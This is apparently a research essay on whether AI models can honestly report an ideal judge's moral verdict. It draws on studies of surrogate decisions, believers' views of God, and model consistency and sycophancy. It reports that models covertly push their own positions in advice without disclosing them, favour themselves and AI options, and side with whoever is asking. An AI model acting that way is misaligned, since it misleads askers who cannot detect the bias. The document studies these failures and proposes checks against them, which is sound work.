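Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how often a model's own position gets into its advice. They put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects including moral dilemmas, public policy and etiquette, and made each model choose a side. In a new conversation, a user then told the model that someone had asked them the same question, and mentioned leaning one way or the other. The model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies from both groups,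 the model never mentioned having a view of its own. Other AI models scored the replies, and no one has yet compared their labels with human ones, but all six models criticised users more often when they leaned against the model's side.

When the researchers asked the same six models to argue for an assigned position, all of them argued either side at close to full strength. So they leaned towards their own side in advice because of how they had learned to give advice, and more ability would not have prevented it.

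The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, draws a distinction that fits this result. AIs will have to apply human concepts such as honesty to situations people have never faced, and Carlsmith wants them to do it in ways people would endorse on reflection. An AI has the *capability* if it is good enough at this kind of reasoning, and the *disposition* if it actually reasons this way when it decides what to say. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to get the capability by default and worries mainly about the disposition. A superintelligent AI would know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, but might not act on that knowledge.

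The answerer's disposition could be especially hard to get right in ethics. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to a case such as medical experiments on pigs, but people still care that it happens their way.

A more able answerer can estimate the verdict more accurately, which helps the asker if it reports its estimate. But the asker's checks stay the same, so S(*q*) doesn't shrink. It may even grow, because an able answerer can find a good argument for an answer that the asker would otherwise have ruled out. Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict that a person will answer a question differently depending on how the AI presents it. Such an AI could choose the presentation as well as the answer.

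Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Many philosophical mistakes do limited harm, and an AI that is honestly unsure can often ask people what they think. Researchers can also study how an AI reasons, not just what it concludes. But these remedies require either an AI that already behaves fairly well or tools that an ordinary asker doesn't have.

### Fifty questions in a thousand

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 normative questions. On 950 of them, either the AI has no relevant preference or the asker can rule out every answer but one. On the other 50, the asker cannot rule out either of two answers, and the AI prefers one of them. A neutral AI, whose preferences have no effect on what it says, might give its preferred answer on 25 of the 50, while a biased one might do so on all 50.

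An asker cannot detect the bias from a single answer. On these questions, a biased AI would always side with its own preference and a neutral AI would do so half the time, so an answer that matches the AI's preference only doubles the odds that the AI is biased. An asker who put the chance of bias at 10% should raise it to about 18%. Even this small update requires the asker to know what the AI prefers.

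The total is much more informative. Anyone who collected the 50 answers and knew the AI's preferences would see that it sided with them every time, which a neutral answerer would do about once in a quadrillion attempts. A more careful AI that sided with its preferences only 35 times would still stand out, because a neutral one would reach 35 or more only about once in 300. But someone would first have to pick out the right 50 questions, because the bias changes only 25 answers in 1,000 and would hardly affect a score for the whole set.

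These calculations assume that the ideal judge would split evenly. Suppose the AI prefers keeping promises, and the ideal judge would side with the promise on 45 of the 50 questions. An AI that always sides with the promise then gets five questions wrong, while one that splits evenly gets at least 20 wrong. In the leisure test, Betley and colleagues could treat a lean as an error because the user had asked for a random choice. But nobody knows how an ideal judge's verdicts on 50 hard moral questions would divide, so the total can show that an AI leans one way but not that the lean is an error.

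### What the ideal judge adds to bad advice

Anyone who receives self-interested advice can reply that it is only the adviser's opinion. That reply is harder to make when the advice is given in an ideal judge's name. An asker can dispute "I think you should move him" as an equal, but rejecting "A fully informed and impartial judge would move him" seems to mean rejecting information and impartiality, even though both statements may rest on the same preference. An answerer can gain some of this authority just by not mentioning itself. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, the model Grok 4.6 reached a verdict in nearly every reply but almost never presented it as its own opinion.

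An answerer that appeals to an ideal judge can also explain any disagreement. Since real people have limited information and a stake in the outcome, the answerer can always say that the asker would agree if they knew more. In the earlier example, the asker would reject 30% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and disagreeing lowered their confidence in the answerer from 70% to 64%. If the answerer persuades them that they would reject 40% of correct answers as well, disagreeing leaves their confidence at 70%, so their own judgment no longer affects whether they believe the answer. The explanation is sometimes true, but an answerer can give it whether its answer is right or wrong.

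The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a similar move in politics in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969). Someone first claims to know what is good for a person better than that person does, which Berlin accepted may be true. They then claim that the person's "real" self has already chosen this good, whatever the actual person says, so forcing it on the person isn't coercion. Berlin called the second claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if they were different as what they in fact choose.

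Berlin was writing about coercion, whereas an asker is free to ignore an AI. The ideal-judge standard also makes a weaker claim than the one Berlin criticized, because it concerns what a judge would say rather than what the asker has already chosen. Still, an ideal advisor of Railton's type speaks for an improved version of the asker, and it is easy to go from "you would choose this if you knew more" to "this is what you really want". Yudkowsky does this when he says that Fred, who asked for box A, in a plain sense wants box B. In Fred's case this is harmless because he can open the boxes and see where the diamond is.

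### Limiting the answerer's choice

A developer can remove much of the answerer's freedom by fixing the idealizing conditions before anyone asks a question. It might specify that the judge starts from the asker's own values, knows whatever the asker could find out within a month, and reflects until another year of thought would change nothing. The answerer then has to predict what that one judge would decide, and can no longer choose among 16. Some scientists write down how they will analyse their data before they collect it for the same reason.

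Even when the conditions for an ideal judge are fixed, the answerer has to interpret them, and research on existing rules for AI suggests how much room this leaves for its own preferences. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. Three AI models, including one of the five being checked, graded the answers by majority vote. In a sample of 1,000 requests that the five models had answered in sharply different ways, all five answers passed 18% of the time. Any two graders agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from reading the rules differently. Rules for an ideal judge would contain words like "impartial" and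 "vividly", which are probably no easier to interpret.

Someone also has to choose the conditions, and a developer could write its own preferences into them, which would affect every answer. A related proposal has a similar problem. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger on normative questions is that a model steers people towards a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. They want models to act as mirrors of society, with the model selecting a suitable reference population for each question. If the model selects the population unsupervised, it is again choosing whose values count. Fixing the conditions in advance is still worthwhile because it keeps the answerer from picking a new judge for each question, but the answerer can still bias its prediction of what that judge would say.

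Publishing the conditions makes it harder for a developer to slip its own preferences into them, because critics can object before anyone relies on the answers. An asker who reads that the judge weighs everyone's interests equally will also understand why the answer gives so little weight to their promise, and may decide that they wanted a different judge. But neither the asker nor the critic can work out the verdict from the conditions. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that a model also tell users when its own position is shaping its advice. Claude Sonnet 5 stated a view of its own in 42% of the replies in which it one-sidedly criticised a user's position, while none of the other five models did so in more than 9%. The researchers don't expect disclosure to cancel the model's influence, but it would at least tell the asker that there is a preference to allow for.

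An asker could also consult several AIs built independently by different developers. Suppose five AIs with unrelated preferences face a question with two plausible answers, and each follows its own preference. All five will agree only one time in 16, so agreement is some evidence that something besides preference influenced their answers. Preferences that differ between AIs will tend to produce disagreement. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour whichever model they believe they are, even when researchers have changed that belief. If the care-home asker asked two such AIs which of them should help to manage their father's care, each would probably recommend itself, and the asker would notice. Zhang and colleagues found subtler differences in preference. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini prioritised emotional depth, and OpenAI's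 models and Grok prioritised efficiency.

Preferences that AIs share are more dangerous because they make AIs agree. According to *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly put AI options first when asked for recommendations in several fields. If an asker wanted to know whether an AI monitoring system could replace a night nurse, five AIs might all say yes for the same bad reason. When AIs disagree, the asker learns that at least one is wrong but not which one, though having them question each other may reveal more.

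An answerer with no relevant preferences has nothing to insert, and this may well cover most of what people ask. But an AI without a preference can look just like one that conceals it. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both declined to reach a verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When the researchers forced them to choose, Sonnet took a strong position on 4% of the questions and Muse on 73%. There is also less reason to expect indifference in moral advice, since every model pushed its own side more than four times harder on moral questions than on policy.

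Researchers who can see inside a model have a better chance of finding a hidden preference. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect which side a model favors from its internal activity. On policy questions, the advice of Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet the probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When they pushed the internal activity away from the model's side, the advice reversed in two of the three models they tested this way. They could do this only with models whose inner workings are public, and an ordinary asker can't do it. A probe also can't show whether the side it finds is the one an ideal judge would take.

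## How people and AI models report the view of an absent judge

People sometimes have to report the judgment of someone they can't consult. Relatives do this when they speak for an unconscious patient, and believers do it when they say what God wants. Researchers have measured how accurate the relatives are and studied what shapes the believers' answers. They have also started to run similar tests on AI language models.

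### Deciding as the patient would

Suppose the care-home asker's father has a stroke and falls into a coma before anyone has decided where he should live. In most US states, his doctors would turn to a *surrogate*, usually a relative, to decide for him. Under a rule called *substituted judgment*, the surrogate must choose what the father would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this rule into a counterfactual question (what the patient would have decided) and a normative claim (that this decision is the ethical one). The ideal-judge standard has the same two parts, but the patient, unlike the ideal judge, is a real person who could once answer questions.

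Researchers ask patients who can still answer what they would want in various imagined emergencies, and separately ask each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The patients' replies serve as *ground truth*, a record of correct answers that doesn't depend on the surrogate being tested. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. In one scenario, patients imagine that they have spent months in a coma after a stroke and probably won't wake up, and say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops. Overall, surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time.

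Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate at predicting patients' wishes than next of kin assigned by law. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were also no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no knowledge of the individual patient. The rule, based on surveys of Americans, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could compare the two methods, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no overall advantage. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule and the surrogates may have been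 right about different patients, since only someone who knows the patient could spot the unusual person who wants treatment even in a permanent coma.

High accuracy can also mean very little when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. They agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted that they would. Two groups answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95% of the time. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the surrogates achieved:

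κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was −0.02 for a question about joining a clinical trial. An AI could get a similarly high score on moral questions if most of them were easy, such as whether to leave one's father at a bus station.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That fits the stroke study, but it seems too harsh as a summary of 16 studies in which surrogates were right about two-thirds of the time. The same paper cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what someone wanted last year can differ from what they want now.

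All of these figures come from people who could still answer. Nobody can ask a patient in a coma whether the surrogate got it right, so researchers have to assume that accuracy in imagined cases is some guide to accuracy in real ones. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving and under stress. Researchers can't use even imagined cases to test reports about an ideal judge, because there is no such judge to give the correct answer.

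Surrogates also tend to overestimate what they know. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% answered correctly, depending on the wish. Out of 11 general wishes, they matched their partner's exact answer on five on average, and knew whether their partner considered the wish important on between eight and nine. Those who felt surer were more often right, but the researchers could learn this only by asking the partners.

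### Choosing for a partner

Surrogates can go wrong by misjudging what the patient wants, or by judging it correctly and then choosing something else. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, looked for both errors in 153 people in relationships. Participants imagined an illness that would kill the patient without a burdensome treatment. If the treatment failed, the patient would be left bedridden in one scenario and permanently unaware in the other. The researchers lowered the chance of success from 90% to 10% and noted where each person stopped accepting the treatment. Participants chose for themselves, chose on their partner's behalf, and predicted what their partner would choose.

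On average, people's predictions of what their partner would choose differed from their own choices by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance. But when they chose for their partner, they accepted treatment at odds about five points worse than they thought their partner would accept, and about seven points worse than they would accept for themselves.

The first result could reflect projection, but the partners may well have wanted similar things, since they had chosen each other and been together for 20 years on average. Batteux and colleagues didn't ask the partners, so they couldn't tell whether the predictions were accurate. A similar average could also hide large errors in both directions.

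The second result compares what people predicted with what the same people then chose, so similarity between partners can't explain it. In interviews from other studies, surrogates describe feeling responsible for keeping the patient alive and not wanting to lose them. Batteux and colleagues analyzed people's predictions and their own preferences together and found that both helped explain what they chose for their partner, with the predictions mattering about twice as much. Past conversations with the partner made people more confident in their choice but no more likely to follow their own prediction.

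### What believers think God thinks

Researchers can check what someone says a partner believes by asking the partner, but they can't ask God. As the psychologist Nicholas Epley put it, "Religious agents don't lend themselves to public polling" (quoted in Yong, 2009, *Creating God in one's own image*). For many believers, God is the closest thing to an ideal judge, someone who knows everything and can't be wrong about right and wrong.

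*Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009) reports seven studies. Nearly all the participants were American Christians. In the first four studies, people gave their own views on social and ethical issues and estimated the views of God and of other people, including Bill Gates, George W. Bush and the average American. The participants included Boston rail commuters, students and a national sample. In every group, people's own views were closer to the views they attributed to God than to those they attributed to anyone else.

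Two experiments show that believers' own opinions at least partly shape the opinions they attribute to God. In one, 145 people read a strong argument on one side of affirmative action and a weak argument on the other. Those who read the strong argument in favour became more supportive, and more likely to think that God was in favour too. In the other, 59 people wrote and performed a speech for or against the death penalty. Their own attitudes moved towards the speech, and so did their estimates of God's attitude, but their estimates of other people's attitudes didn't. Religious teaching hadn't changed during the experiments, so it can't explain these shifts. Outside the laboratory, believers may also get their opinions from their religion, especially on subjects such as abortion that churches often preach about. The researchers asked for people's own views first to reduce this effect. A seventh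 study, with brain scans of 17 people, found that thinking about God's views and thinking about one's own produced similar activity in a region linked to thoughts about oneself.

David Killoren, quoted in the blog post *Vox Dei*, explains without appealing to bias why people's moral views match the views they attribute to God. If someone thinks the death penalty is wrong and that God knows every moral truth, they have to conclude that God thinks it is wrong. Likewise, anyone who accepts the ideal-judge standard and believes the care-home asker should move their father must, to be consistent, believe that the judge would say so. A close match between an answerer's opinion and the verdict it reports therefore doesn't show that the answerer has done anything wrong.

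The people who read a good argument for affirmative action had some reason to revise their view of what is right, and therefore of what God thinks. But performing a speech on one side of the death penalty isn't evidence for that side. If it changes what people think God wants, their reports of God's view depend on something unrelated to whether the view is true. Epley and colleagues compare this to a faulty compass, which may "point people further in whatever direction they are already facing".

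Killoren's argument also doesn't cover traits unrelated to morality. Jackson, Hester and Gray (2018), in *The faces of God in America*, showed 511 American Christians 300 pairs of blurred faces and asked which face in each pair looked more like God. The averaged image from older participants looked older than the one from younger participants, and the image from people who considered themselves attractive was more attractive. There was no such effect for gender, and only a marginal one for race. Christians aren't taught that God is about their own age, so people do seem to fill in an absent mind or face with details of their own.

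But believers sometimes think God's views differ from their own. Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues (2020), in *God Values the Lives of My Out-Group More Than I Do*, asked people in Fiji whether a man should give his life to save five children from a burning house. Among Christians, 64% said a Christian man should do it if the children were Christian, and 47% if they were Muslim. When asked what God would prefer, 84% said God would want him to save the Christian children, and 90% the Muslim ones. For religious Jews in Israel, the difference between their own views and those they attributed to God was much smaller. They said the man should save Jewish children 55% of the time and Palestinian children 24% of the time, and thought God would want this 54% and 29% of the time.

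The Fijian answers are encouraging for the ideal-judge standard, because asking about God's preference led people to report a more impartial view than their own. They may have thought God asks for more than duty requires, which would explain why they said God wanted something the man didn't have to do. Even so, they evidently had some idea of what impartiality involves and could apply it against their own side. The care-home question is harder because impartiality doesn't determine how much a promise weighs. On questions like that, people may have little to draw on except their own opinion. However, according to the University of Chicago's announcement of the study that made the compass comparison, its researchers allowed that God's presumed views might guide people who are unsure of their own.

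### The moral leanings of models

Language models can weigh moral concerns differently from the people they might speak for. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major developers a survey based on Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of the public, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be better at speaking for the public.

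*OMIT the Action* (2026) studies omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. It cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which reported that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. Omission bias would matter to the person asking about the care home, because leaving the father where he is can look like doing nothing. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describe how models' moral judgments can also shift with a prompt's format or with morally irrelevant emotional details.

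Models that deliberate together may keep their leanings and gain a new one. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds. With all six models tested, the groups became more willing than a single copy to approve of breaking a moral norm for the greater good. Human groups shift in the same direction, though mostly for different reasons. A developer who simulated an ideal judge's reflection by having copies of a model confer might get a more utilitarian verdict just because the copies conferred.

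Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions described a defendant who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and others described one who mocked the court. Half supplied a precedent for upholding the conviction and half a precedent for overturning it. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done. Many other models did much the same.

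GPT-4o was the more impartial of the two if impartiality means applying the rules to everyone alike. But experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule because they think it gives an unjust result, and an ideal judge might do that too. Posner and Saran conclude that whether the model was a better or worse judge may depend on questions legal scholars have argued about for centuries.

### How well models predict real groups

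Models are very good at predicting what people think on average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various acts are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of the 555 combinations had about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96%.

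The comparison favours the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. A person who thinks it's fine to sing in a lift would count as inaccurate. The questions were also more about manners than morals. Still, surrogates struggled to beat a simple population rule, and these models are far better at estimating what most people think, which is the knowledge such a rule uses.

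The models' errors were systematic. GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 9, but they rated it 7.7. It also wrongly predicted that they would disapprove of reading in church. Models from different developers tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

An average also gives little information about opinion on a question that divides people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews research in which models imitate average people well, but their answers drift towards the middle and understate how much real opinions vary. If half of a group would keep the care-home promise whatever the consequences and half would give it no weight, a model might describe everyone as thinking it matters somewhat.

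Models can keep a prediction about people separate from their own answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. All six nearly always answered that reporting is right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary but that people don't.

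When the models said what they would do themselves, their answers followed what they had called right rather than what they had predicted people would do. Believers' own views are likewise closer to those they attribute to God than to those they attribute to the average American. Both patterns have the same two possible explanations. A model may project its preferences onto what it calls right, or it may try to do what it independently takes to be right. Training probably plays a part, since developers reward models for saying they would act well.

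### Asking a model to stand outside

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a model's verdict changes when it speaks for an ideal judge. The nearest test is in *ABHBench* (2026), which puts a model in the position of an android that has to act in a tense situation, for instance by deciding whether to shoot. The researchers also rewrote the prompt so that the model was an outside observer who said which option it preferred. They asked each model 118 times. Three models changed a great deal when they had only the text to go on:

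| Model | Shoots as the android | Prefers shooting as an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 87.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% | 24.6% |

When these three models were asked for an observer's preference, their answers moved further apart, and the range grew from 49 to 67 percentage points. The answers should have moved closer together if stepping outside the situation gave models access to a shared impartial view. These models showed the most striking changes, so others may behave more consistently. The prompt also didn't ask for the observer to be impartial or well informed.

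Another approach is to give the model a particular person's point of view. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged how much blame the narrator of a personal dilemma deserved. A model told to answer as the narrator or the narrator's opponent tended to blame the other side. GPT-4o blamed the narrator less with no assigned character than with any of the characters, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the narrator more without a character. So a model's ordinary judgment isn't simply an average of the judgments it gives in character.

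Askers' inability to check an AI's answer is a problem for an appealing idea in *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026). The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents, but people can't forget who they are. *Justice After Identity* suggests that a language model might reach impartiality another way, because it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people and is none of them. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", but lists three other things that could produce the same impartial-sounding prose. The model might average the opinions in its training text, repeat the outlook of the educated English-speaking institutions that wrote much of it, or use the inclusive language that its developer rewarded.

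### What carries over from people

Researchers can score a prediction, whether a person or a model makes it, only if it is about people who can answer. A model's success in predicting the Americans' answers still shows that it can learn what people think from text, which is useful if the ideal judge starts from people's values.

Some researchers want to train a language model on a patient's messages and other records so that it can predict what treatment the patient would want. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the records show what the patient wanted, doctors can read them directly. If they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but one based at best on what similar people want. The first half of this argument may not always hold, since a model might notice a pattern across thousands of messages that no doctor has time to read.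 But the argument is stronger for an ideal judge, who has left no messages at all, so a model that reports what the judge would decide always has to base its answer on something else.

The causes of human error apply less well to language models. A surrogate may choose more treatment because they can't bear to lose the patient, and couples may predict each other well because they are alike. A language model has no such relationships, but the text it learned from can cause errors. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes models that treat what people do as evidence of what they prefer, even when the behaviour plainly doesn't show a preference. If many families in the training text moved their fathers into care because they could afford nothing else, a model might infer that they thought it best.

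Models are also easier to experiment on than people. Epley and colleagues could change each participant's opinion only slightly, and couldn't then restore it and ask again. Researchers could make thousands of copies of a model, change a preference in half of them, and ask them all the same questions in fresh conversations.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could use several hundred moral dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. The model would answer each dilemma in three separate conversations. In the first, it would say what the person should do. In the second, it would say what an ideal judge would decide, with the idealizing conditions written out. In the third, it would predict what most people in a real group would say, and researchers could check that prediction by asking the group.

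A difference between the first two sets of answers would show that the instruction to speak for a judge has some effect. If there were no difference, the model might already be answering impartially, or it might be treating the judge as another name for itself. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to do what Epley and colleagues did and change the model's own preference. They could train it to favour A for reasons unrelated to the dilemmas, or push its internal activity towards A, as Pradhan and colleagues did with models that were giving advice. They would then repeat all three sets of questions. If Δown is the change in how often the model chooses A in its own voice, and Δjudge is the change when it speaks for the judge, then:

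carry-over = Δjudge / Δown

Suppose the model's own answers go from 50% A to 80% A, and its answers for the judge go from 52% to 76%. The carry-over is 24/30, or 0.8, so most of the planted preference has carried over to its answers for the judge. If its predictions for the real group moved by only three points over the same period, the model can evidently keep its preference out of reports about real people. This would match the pattern Epley and colleagues found in believers.

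Researchers must plant the preference without giving the model reasons for it. If they changed the model's preference with a good argument for A, then by Killoren's reasoning its report of what the ideal judge would decide should change too, and a high carry-over would not be a fault.

Neuman proposes three changes that would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to use invented groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", so that the model can't rely on familiar political scripts. The second is to compare a model before and after its developer trains it to be helpful and inoffensive, which would show where an impartial tone comes from. The third is to vary the veil of ignorance. A person with an equal chance of being anyone might choose whatever gives the highest average welfare, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, while Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever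 is worst off. A model that is really following its instructions should respond to such differences in the judge's description.

The researchers should also add facts that ought to change the verdict. For the care-home question, they might add that the father has told a nurse he no longer wants to hold his child to the promise. A model that gave the same answer whatever it was told would have a carry-over of zero, but its reports of the judge's view would be useless.

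## What consistency checks show

Askers can't plant a preference in a model, but they can ask it the same question twice. A *consistency check* tests whether answers to related questions fit together. It needs no ground truth, so it works as well for normative questions as for factual ones. The care-home asker could run the six main checks in an afternoon.

| Check | What the asker does | What a consistent AI does |
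|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks "Should I move my father into a home?" and then "Would it be right for my father to go into residential care?" | Gives the same answer |
| Reordering options | Lists the home first, then lists it last | Gives the same answer |
| Swapping the narrator | Has a sister who opposes the move describe the same facts | Gives the same answer about what the asker should do |
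| Changing an irrelevant detail | Says they made the promise on a Sunday instead of a Tuesday | Gives the same answer |
| Transitivity | Compares the home, a hired nurse and full-time care by the asker, two at a time | Prefers the home to full-time care if it prefers the home to the nurse and the nurse to full-time care |
| Principle and cases | Asks whether promises lapse when circumstances change unforeseeably, then asks about this promise and others | Applies its own principle each time |

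Four of the checks repeat one question with a change to its wording, order, narrator or a detail. The transitivity and principle checks use different questions whose answers limit one another. For example, if an AI prefers the home to the nurse, the nurse to full-time care, and full-time care to the home, no ranking fits its answers. An asker who followed those answers one comparison at a time would keep switching between the options without settling on one.

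### Why a failed check is informative

The function J\* assigns one verdict to each question. If an AI recommends the home when the asker lists it first and recommends against it when they list it last, at most one of those answers matches the verdict, and neither does if the verdict is that either choice is permissible. The asker therefore learns that this AI has made a mistake, even without knowing the verdict. If two AIs disagreed instead, the asker could not tell from the disagreement which one was mistaken.

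Failed consistency checks also set a minimum for an AI's error rate. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions in two wordings each, and the two answers conflict on 24 of them. At least 24 of the 200 answers, or 12%, are wrong. The true rate could be much higher, because two matching answers can both be wrong.

A failed consistency check suggests that the answer depended on something irrelevant, so even the correct answer was correct partly by luck, but it doesn't show which answer that is. This inference holds only if the two versions ask the same question. If the sister mentions that the father has released the asker from the promise, a different answer is a sensible response to new information.

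### How often models fail

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, from March 2026, measured how easily small changes alter a model's judgment. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts, each on whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

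Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. These edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as unusually warm weather. Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so chance could explain most of the 7.5%. Changes of viewpoint altered 24.3% of verdicts. Some of these rewrites turned "I" into "the main person", and others kept the first person but replaced the forum's slang with "Am I at fault?"

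| Model | Verdict varied over three runs of the same text | Surface edit changed verdict | Change of viewpoint changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

If a change of viewpoint leaves the question the same, at least 12% of the judgments in those pairs were wrong. But it may sometimes change the question, because a person can behave like an asshole without being at fault for what happened, and the researchers acknowledge that a retelling can change how deliberate an act seems.

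Verdicts that change with the instructions are harder to excuse, because the story stays the same. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict rather than after, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Models built to reason at length before answering did little better, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing in a similar test.

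The models failed most often on close calls. The rewrites changed a model's verdict 8.9% of the time when it had originally blamed the other party, and 54% of the time when it had blamed no one. In one such post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

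In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite a study of distractors by Shaw and colleagues, which found that irrelevant emotional details can shift judgments by more than 30% even in fairly clear cases.

### Siding with whoever asks

An AI that sides with whoever is talking to it is more troubling than one that errs at random, because random errors favour no one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ELEPHANT*, using 1,591 conflicts from the same forum in which users had judged that the poster was not in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's side, and 11 models judged whether each narrator was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

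This design does not require deciding whose morals are correct. A model with unusual values might reach the wrong verdict, but the verdict should be the same whoever tells the story. The exception is a conflict in which nobody did anything wrong, where clearing both sides would be right. Cheng and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by using conflicts in which the crowd had picked a side, but the crowd could have been wrong about some of them.

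Suppose the care-home asker and their sister consult the same AI separately. It tells the asker that an ideal judge would approve of the move, and tells the sister that an ideal judge would insist on keeping the promise. Each can now claim the support of an impartial judge, and neither will discover that the answers conflict unless they compare them.

An asker might try to avoid this by describing the conflict as if it had happened to strangers. In the study, GPT-4o still cleared both sides 35% of the time when this was done, down from 40%, and the rate for a large Llama model barely changed.

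Researchers usually reach models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, while most askers use an app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the two-sided test both ways in spring 2026, using 1,000 conflicts and newer models. They kept extended reasoning off or low where they could control it. The models cleared both sides at these rates:

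| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
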